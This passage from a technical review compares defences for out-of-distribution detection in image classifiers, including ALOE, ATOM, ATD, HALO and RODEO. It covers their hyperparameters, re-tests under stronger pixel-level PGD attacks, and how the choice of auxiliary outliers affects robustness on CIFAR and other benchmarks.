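Raising the outlier weight η improved AUROC on clean images and under all three attacks, but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Because AUROC rose even under attacks on inliers, the larger weight did not worsen the ranking of inliers against outliers. It could still make false alarms easier to trigger if the detector's threshold stays the same.

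Changing γ had no consistent effect. A value of 0.5 gave the best AUROC under attack and the best classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the value chosen for CIFAR-100 was 0.2.

The penalty weight β, with β₁ = β₂, matters most. A small β gives high clean accuracy and high clean AUROC, but weak detection when the attack perturbs both inliers and outliers. Setting β = 6 gives better detection than β = 3 under this two-sided attack, but worse detection under either one-sided attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute the weaker one-sided results to the lower clean AUROC at β = 6. A one-sided attack reduces AUROC less, so the clean AUROC has more influence on the result.

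They then varied β₁ and β₂ separately to tune the detector for one kind of attack. Resistance to inlier attacks peaked at β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 2, and resistance to outlier attacks at β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 5. More extreme values harmed both. Compared with the default, the first setting gains only 0.4 points under inlier attacks and the second only 0.6 under outlier attacks, about as much as the results vary between runs. The setting tuned for inlier attacks also beats the default under outlier attacks. They apparently picked these settings by their scores on the same six outlier sets, which slightly biases the comparison in favour of the chosen settings. In practice, keeping the two penalties roughly balanced is enough, since fine adjustment gains very little.

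### Lowering the energy of generated outliers

Botschen and colleagues keep the joint objective's attack on outliers but drop its attack on inliers, which puts their method in the same row as ACET in the earlier table of special cases. They call it adversarial outlier exposure (AOE), the name that Chen and colleagues gave to the opposite combination of attacked inliers and clean outliers.

Their search uses a different quantity from ACET's. The energy of an input is

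E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

where fᵢ(x) are the logits. Low energy is supposed to mark inliers. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the energy is −2.41. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy to −7.41 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so energy retains information about the size of the logits that confidence discards. It also has a theoretical appeal, because a classifier can be read as a model of the data in which the density at x is proportional to exp(−E(x)).

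For each outlier, Botschen and colleagues take one step that lowers its energy, x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓE(x)), and then apply the ordinary outlier exposure loss to x̂ with λ = 0.5. One step takes much less compute than RATIO's 20 to 40. However, the step lowers energy, while the loss rewards uniform predictions. Ten logits all equal to 10 give a uniform prediction and so the lowest possible loss, but their energy is −12.3, far lower than the −2.3 that ten logits of zero would give. The loss can therefore be at its minimum for an outlier that an energy-based detector would still accept.

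Botschen and colleagues also change the source of the outliers. They draw about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator that they train only on the inlier dataset, and sample with more randomness than usual to get distorted images. They then fine-tune an already trained classifier for ten epochs. Performance levels off at a fairly small number of outliers, so they don't need a large dataset like Tiny Images.

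Perturbing inliers too, to raise their energy, significantly degraded performance. Leaving the inliers clean keeps accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.4% on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.6% for plain training, but gives up protection against attacks that cause false alarms.

Two of their ablations suggest that the perturbation acts mostly as data augmentation. The table shows AUROC in percent on unattacked images, with energy as the score.

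| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| with random noise | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| with the energy step | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Random noise brings nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and about 70% of it on CIFAR-100. PGD, a stronger search, consistently gave worse results than the single step. The step size of 0.5 is also much larger than in the other methods. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is half the range, or about 16 times the radius of 8/255. The robustness test used only a one-step attack on the outliers, so it is weak evidence about resistance to PGD.

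### A smoother loss surface without outliers

Li and colleagues drop the outlier loss, arguing that large auxiliary datasets are impractical. Their method, Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense, changes the attack on inliers, the losses, the weight update and the detection score.

The training attack is Jitter, which aims at the predicted class. It rescales the logits so that the largest has a size of 10, applies the softmax, and looks for the perturbation that moves the result furthest from the correct label. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 both become 10, 5 and 0, so a network can't weaken the attack by keeping its logits small. Jitter also adds random noise to the output during the search.

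The inlier loss is the sum of three terms. The first is cross-entropy. The second places the network's features on a sphere, pulls each image towards the centre of its class and pushes the centres apart. The third groups images of the same class in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like data. At test time, the score is the distance from an image's features to the k-th nearest training inlier and does not use the network's confidence.

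Adversarial training tends to make the loss change abruptly when the weights change a little. To address this, Li and colleagues use a version of sharpness-aware minimisation adapted to curved spaces, in which each weight update has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, and move the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Compute a new gradient at that worse position.
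3. Return to the original weights and apply the new gradient there.

Training thus favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It requires two gradient computations per update instead of one.

In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ablation, the Jitter attack matters far more than the smoothing. Each result is an average over clean images and five attacks. With neither component, the network has an AUROC of 79.5% and an FPR95 of 69.1%. Smoothing alone changes these to 80.4% and 73.4%, Jitter alone to 94.5% and 32.4%, and both together to 94.8% and 27.7%. Adding smoothing to the attack therefore lowers FPR95 by about five points and barely changes AUROC.

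Replacing Jitter with PGD lowered the average AUROC to 71.7%, worse than no adversarial training. Li and colleagues conclude that PGD prepares a network poorly for other attacks, but PGD settings that don't suit this combination of losses seem a more likely cause. The PGD-trained network reached only 60.3% on clean images, and PGD has produced working detectors in ALOE, RATIO and HALO.

Without outliers in training, nothing directly stops an attacker from moving an outlier's features towards an inlier class. The method relies on compact classes to leave most of the feature space empty, and on attacks on inliers to make the features hard to move. Jitter, the training attack, raises the classification error and doesn't target the nearest-neighbour distance that the detector uses, so it matches the detection score even less closely than the training attack in ALOE does.

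## Do the claims survive stronger attacks?

ALOE's claims hold up only for small perturbations. When the perturbation radius is eight times that of its original test and the attack perturbs both inliers and outliers, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls from 91.3% to 28.7%, far below chance. In a later benchmark, adversarial training without outliers did better than ALOE on average under every attack. Neither comparison includes RATIO, because the researchers treat it as ALOE with a different norm.

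### The re-test at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained the existing defences with an l∞ radius of 8/255 and attacked them at the same radius, using ten-step PGD with one random start against each detector's own score. The auxiliary outliers were food photographs from Food-101. The test outliers came from eight sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), Tiny ImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, and photographs of birds, flowers and everyday objects.

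The table gives AUROC in percent. AT, HAT and AOE attack the inliers in training. AT and HAT use no outliers, and AOE adds clean ones. AT, HAT, AOE and ALOE use confidence as the detection score. ATOM and ATD use their own scores and were attacked with 100 steps instead of ten.

| Inliers | Method | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
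| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 60.3 | 32.4 | 25.0 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 61.2 | 39.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOE | 56.6 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 70.1 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
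| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 92.5 | 8.9 | 72.8 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

ALOE is still the best of the four confidence-based methods on clean images and when the attack perturbs only inliers. Its distinctive feature, attacking the outliers in training, added 13 points of AUROC over AOE under the two-sided attack at 1/255. Here it adds only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lowers AUROC by 3 points on CIFAR-100. Oddly, training on attacked outliers still adds 12 points on CIFAR-10 when the attack perturbs the inliers, but only one point when the attack perturbs the outliers.

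Other detection scores help somewhat. On CIFAR-100, scoring the ALOE network by Mahalanobis distance instead of confidence raises its AUROC under the two-sided attack from 12.7% to 26.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best result from an older defence is 41.5%, from HAT with OpenMax, a score that recalibrates the logits class by class. All of these AUROCs are below chance. Networks without adversarial training do even worse. A large pretrained vision transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.5% on clean images to 0.0% under the two-sided attack.

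If the ten-step attack was too weak, it would have made ALOE look better than it is. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that extra steps made little difference to their HALO network, which had an AUROC of 62.2% under a ten-step two-sided attack and 61.8% under a 120-step one.

### Why attacking both sides does so much damage

Attacking only the inliers lowers ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 18 points, and attacking only the outliers lowers it by 31. Attacking both lowers it by 56, more than the sum of the two. ATD shows the same pattern, with drops of 11 and 8 points under the one-sided attacks and 25 under the two-sided attack.

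Attacking both inliers and outliers in effect doubles the attacker's budget, so it also reverses the ranking of inlier-outlier pairs whose score gap is too wide for an attack on either side alone. The more such pairs a detector has, the more a one-sided test overstates its robustness.

### What explains ALOE's fall?

The re-test differs from the ALOE paper's own test in at least three ways: the radius is eight times as large, the auxiliary outliers come from Food-101 instead of 80 Million Tiny Images, and the test outliers are different. No experiment changed these one at a time, but adversarial training on inliers alone helps to roughly separate their effects. It uses no auxiliary outliers, so the change in their source can't affect it.

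Its AUROC under the two-sided attack fell 49 points, from 66.7% in the ALOE paper to 17.4% in the re-test. The larger radius, the new test sets and smaller differences in training must account for all of that drop. ALOE's AUROC fell 63 points. The switch to Food-101 may explain some of the extra 14 points, but ALOE also started higher, so its AUROC had more room to drop.

The radius is probably the main cause. In the ALOE paper's own experiments, which used the same auxiliary and test outliers throughout, ALOE had already lost 16 points by a radius of 4/255. The training search in the re-test may also have been too short. Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed each method's original recipe. If that included ALOE's formula for the number of PGD steps, the search took nine steps of one brightness level each, too few to cross a ball of radius 8/255, which is sixteen levels wide.

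Food-101 contains many kinds of dish but no animals, vehicles or landscapes, so a network can learn to be unsure about food and little else. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's approach works only when the auxiliary outliers closely resemble the test outliers, which they think is rare. But ALOE still does poorly at this radius in HALO's benchmark, which trains on a more varied set of photographs. Its AUROC there is 35.9% under the two-sided attack.

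This doesn't refute ALOE's original results at 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues claimed only that its test was too mild. Whether it was depends on how much an attacker can change an image without anyone noticing.

### How ATD does better

ATD removes the last layer of a classifier already made robust with HAT, then trains a small network to separate the features of attacked inliers from those of attacked real outliers and of fake outliers produced by a generator. ATD doesn't attack the fake outliers during training because the generator is already trained to produce ones that the small network mistakes for inliers.

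Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from the classifier it starts with. On CIFAR-10, ATD's AUROC under the two-sided attack is 69.3%. Training the small network without attacks lowers it to 51.1%, while replacing the HAT classifier with an ordinary one lowers it to 2.9%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested whether ATD merely hides its gradients from PGD. They built perturbations on seven other detectors and applied them to ATD. Its AUROC stayed at 86.5% or higher, compared with 69.3% under a direct attack. If ATD's gradients were misleading, these perturbations might well have done more damage than the direct attack.

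### What training on attacked outliers alone leaves open

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the same group as ALOE, is a useful contrast because it attacks only outliers in training. It trains a classifier with one extra class for outliers and uses that class's probability as the detection score. It trains on clean inliers and attacks half of the outliers, with a radius of 8/255.

In the ATOM paper's own tests with attacks on outliers, ATOM reached an AUROC of 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on CIFAR-100, while outlier exposure scored below 1% on both. ATOM also did well on some attacks it had not trained on. When the pixel perturbation was combined with the most damaging of 75 common corruptions, such as blur, ATOM still reached an AUROC of 86.7% on CIFAR-10, but its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 93%.

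None of this protects the inliers. In the 8/255 re-test, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls from 98.3% without an attack to 15.6% when PGD perturbs only the inliers. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC under this attack is 8.9%. An attacker can therefore make the detector reject almost any inlier, such as a stop sign, because training did not prevent small changes from raising the probability of the outlier class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues left ATOM out of their main comparison because it is vulnerable to inlier attacks and was never claimed to resist them.

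ATOM's score against outlier attacks also varies a lot between papers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, it is 88.9% in the ATOM paper, 44.7% in the 8/255 re-test and 64.6% on average in HALO's benchmark. The three tests use different test outliers, and HALO's benchmark also uses different auxiliary outliers. A detector's robustness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which outlier sets were used.

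### HALO's benchmark

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained seven methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, 50-epoch schedule and radius of 8/255. They used CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, textures and Places365 from the standard OpenOOD benchmark as test outliers. The auxiliary outliers were TIN597, a set of photographs that does not overlap with the Tiny ImageNet test images. At test time, they attacked each method's own kind of score using PGD with 40 steps.

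These are AUROC values in percent, averaged over the six test sets.

| Method | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| OSAD | 79.1 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

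The values for TRADES and HALO differ slightly from those in the ablation described earlier, which averaged three training runs.

TRADES and OSAD train on attacked inliers but no outliers, yet both beat ALOE under each of the three attacks. ALOE also trains on outliers but gains very little from them at this radius. One possible reason is that ALOE's loss contains only attacked images, whereas HALO and TRADES keep a separate loss on clean images. With large balls around both inliers and outliers, the network may become unsure about inliers too, which leaves a smaller gap for the attack to close. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the result might also look different if Lyons Keenan and colleagues had tuned ALOE's outlier weight for the new radius.

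The HALO paper reports average AUROC gains over the next best method of 3.15 points on clean images, 8.99 when PGD attacks inliers, 6.79 when it attacks outliers and 5.44 when it attacks both. Each gain is the average, over six test sets, of HALO's score minus that of the best robust competitor on that set, so the next best method varies by test set. The comparison leaves out OE and ATOM because they resist at most one kind of attack, which is why HALO can rank first on clean images with a lower clean AUROC than either.

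Under the two-sided attack, HALO leads ATD by 12.9 points on average and ALOE by 25.9. The reported gain is only 5.44, mainly because of MNIST, where ATD reaches 95.5% and HALO 77.1%. ATD averages 39.6% on the other five datasets, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that it overfits to MNIST, which is very simple.

ATD's scores here are also much lower than the 69.3% that Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported. According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the original ATD used a robust classifier trained on extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by another network. They left out this extra data to make the comparison fair. When they gave it to both methods and trained for 400 epochs, ATD's average under the two-sided attack rose to 59.1% and HALO's was 60.8%. Most of HALO's lead over ATD therefore depends on how much inlier data is available, although HALO still leads on every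 set except MNIST.

On CIFAR-100, no method in this benchmark reaches 50% under the two-sided attack, but ATD reached 55.3% in the 8/255 re-test. The extra data and different test sets are again likely reasons for the conflict.

Each of these comparisons comes from a paper introducing a new method, and the new method came out ahead every time. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the others. ALOE's poor result is more credible than most because two unconnected groups found it with different networks, outliers and scores.

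### RATIO and the newest detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe RATIO's objective as the same as ALOE's except for the l2 norm, and test only ALOE. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do the same, and explain in a footnote that they chose ALOE because they also work with the l∞ norm. The choice is reasonable, but ALOE's results don't necessarily apply to RATIO, which uses a much stronger search for damaging outliers in training, with 20 to 40 steps, and gives outliers a larger radius than inliers.

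RATIO's detector would probably reject many inliers under an l∞ attack of radius 8/255, though its classification results allow only a rough estimate. RATIO-0.5 classifies 91.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 37.7% under that attack. By the argument used earlier for ALOE, at least 53% of the test images therefore have a point within that radius where the confidence is 0.50 or lower. Such a failure would not contradict the RATIO paper, because the attack goes well outside the l2 balls that RATIO trained on.

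Newer papers tend to compare their methods with ATD instead of ALOE. Li and colleagues report that their defence, which trains without outliers, improves on ATD by 7.47 points of AUROC and 14.91 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-10, and by 10.18 and 17.71 points on CIFAR-100. Each figure averages six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. Testing several attacks is better than relying on PGD alone, but averaging the results can hide a failure. A detector with an AUROC of 50% under one attack and 95% in the other five conditions would average 87.5%, but a determined attacker would use the attack that reduces it to 50%.

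Stoica and colleagues avoid adversarial training, arguing that methods such as ALOE and ATOM require a lot of computation and can't protect an already trained network. Chen and colleagues did need about 21 hours to train ATOM on one graphics processor, compared with 2.5 hours for a plain network and 5 for outlier exposure.

Their detector, ROSS, instead adds random noise to many copies of an image and scores each copy with an existing detector. It takes the median score, and also measures how widely the scores spread around the median. The scores of outliers tend to spread more. If the median M is above a threshold T, which 95% of inliers exceed, ROSS increases the excess:

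score = T + (M − T) · (1 + λ/spread)

Here λ scales the bonus and is unrelated to the outlier weight. Suppose T is 0.6, λ is 0.05 and two images have a median of 0.8. If the spread is 0.02 for one and 0.10 for the other, their final scores are 1.3 and 0.9. Images with a median below T get no bonus, because some outliers have steady but low scores.

Stoica and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 40 points over earlier methods under attack, and say that ROSS resists both attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it. They credit this partly to ROSS not needing gradients. But an attacker can still compute gradients by averaging them over many noisy copies of an image. A test that attacked only the underlying detector would therefore overstate the protection ROSS provides.

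### How much depends on the auxiliary outliers?

The choice of auxiliary outliers can matter as much as the training objective. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, several of whom also worked on ATD, trained ALOE and ATD on Tiny ImageNet and then repeated the training with house numbers, MNIST digits or random noise instead. Both methods became much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. (Tiny ImageNet is a different collection from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the starting point was not quite the original ALOE.)

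They explain the result with a simple model. Inliers follow a bell curve centered at zero with standard deviation 1. Test outliers follow the same curve centered at 4, and training outliers follow it centered at some other distance, a′. The best boundary for the training data is halfway between zero and a′. An attack can move every point by 0.5 towards the wrong side of the boundary.

| Centre of training outliers (a′) | Boundary | False alarms under attack | Missed outliers under attack |
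|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 1% | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69% |

When the training outliers are far from the inliers, the boundary can end up far from the inliers too, and the detector then accepts the test outliers. The variety of the training outliers also matters, because if they all lie in one direction, the boundary is a straight line, and the detector accepts any outlier from the opposite direction. If they surround the inliers, the boundary encloses the inliers.

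ATOM's experiments show that training outliers can be too close to the inliers, because the closest ones may actually be inliers. Before each epoch, Chen and colleagues draw 400,000 auxiliary outliers (for the CIFAR datasets), rank them by how inlier-like the current network scores them, and train on a block of 100,000 from the ranking. The setting q decides where the block starts, with q = 0 picking the most inlier-like images and q = 0.75 the least. The values below are AUROC in percent with attacks on the test outliers only. All auxiliary outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

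| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
| 0.125 | 82.9 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| 0.25 | 71.3 | 94.8 | 82.7 |
| 0.5 | 65.6 | 95.2 | 88.0 |
| 0.75 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 78.7 |

With house numbers as inliers, the most inlier-like images work best by far as outliers, because almost none of them are house numbers. With the CIFAR datasets, they work worst, because Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR's own classes, which the network then learns to reject. Each value comes from a single training run, so the small differences in the CIFAR columns mean little. On CIFAR-10, choosing outliers at random instead of from the ranking gave 68.6% with the same objective and attack.

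Chen and colleagues also tried random crops of ImageNet photographs as auxiliary outliers, which contain far fewer copies of CIFAR's classes. With these crops, the most inlier-like images worked best on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's FPR95 on clean images fell from 32.3% to 15.5%. These results are encouraging for anyone who needs to replace the withdrawn Tiny Images, but researchers have not settled on a single substitute. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used Food-101 and Lyons Keenan and colleagues used TIN597, so their ALOE scores are not directly comparable.

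RODEO generates its outliers instead of collecting them. It finds words close in meaning to each inlier class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". An image generator then adds some noise to a real inlier and redraws it to match the new words. RODEO discards any result that still looks too much like the original class. It then trains a classifier with an extra outlier class on attacked versions of both the inliers and the generated outliers.

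Mirzaei and colleagues compared outlier sources while keeping the rest of the training the same. In this test, the inliers are one class and the outliers are the other classes of the same dataset. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first on clean images and then under a 1,000-step PGD attack on both inliers and outliers.

| Inliers | Random noise | ImageNet photographs | RODEO's generated outliers |
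|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 → 15.2 | 87.3 → 69.3 | 87.4 → 70.2 |
| MNIST digits | 60.1 → 11.6 | 90.0 → 42.8 | 99.4 → 94.6 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 → 0.5 | 61.8 → 1.3 | 87.3 → 68.6 |
| Mean of six datasets | 54.8 → 7.1 | 76.6 → 36.5 | 85.1 → 65.6 |

On CIFAR-10, RODEO's generated outliers are no better than ordinary ImageNet photographs, which already look like CIFAR images. On digits and medical scans, the generated outliers work far better, since nothing in ImageNet resembles a CT scan. RODEO's generator relies on models pretrained on millions of captioned images, so part of the gain comes from outside data.

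In the usual out-of-distribution test, RODEO and ATD nearly tie on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 69.5% and 69.1% under the two-sided attack. On CIFAR-100, RODEO leads ATD 64.7% to 54.8%, and ALOE reaches 24.9%. For CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and colleagues list ALOE at 97.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, and ATOM at 82.7% and 24.4%. These two entries look swapped, because ATOM had the higher clean score in the 8/255 re-test. If so, ALOE's result under attack is 24.4%, close to the 28.7% in the re-test.

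ALOE does especially badly when the outliers are unfamiliar classes from the same dataset as the inliers. Mirzaei and colleagues randomly split the classes of CIFAR-10 into 60% inliers and 40% outliers, five times. ALOE's AUROC was 52.4% without any attack, barely better than guessing, and 25.6% under the two-sided attack. ATD scored 49.0% and 32.4%, and RODEO scored 79.6% and 62.7%.
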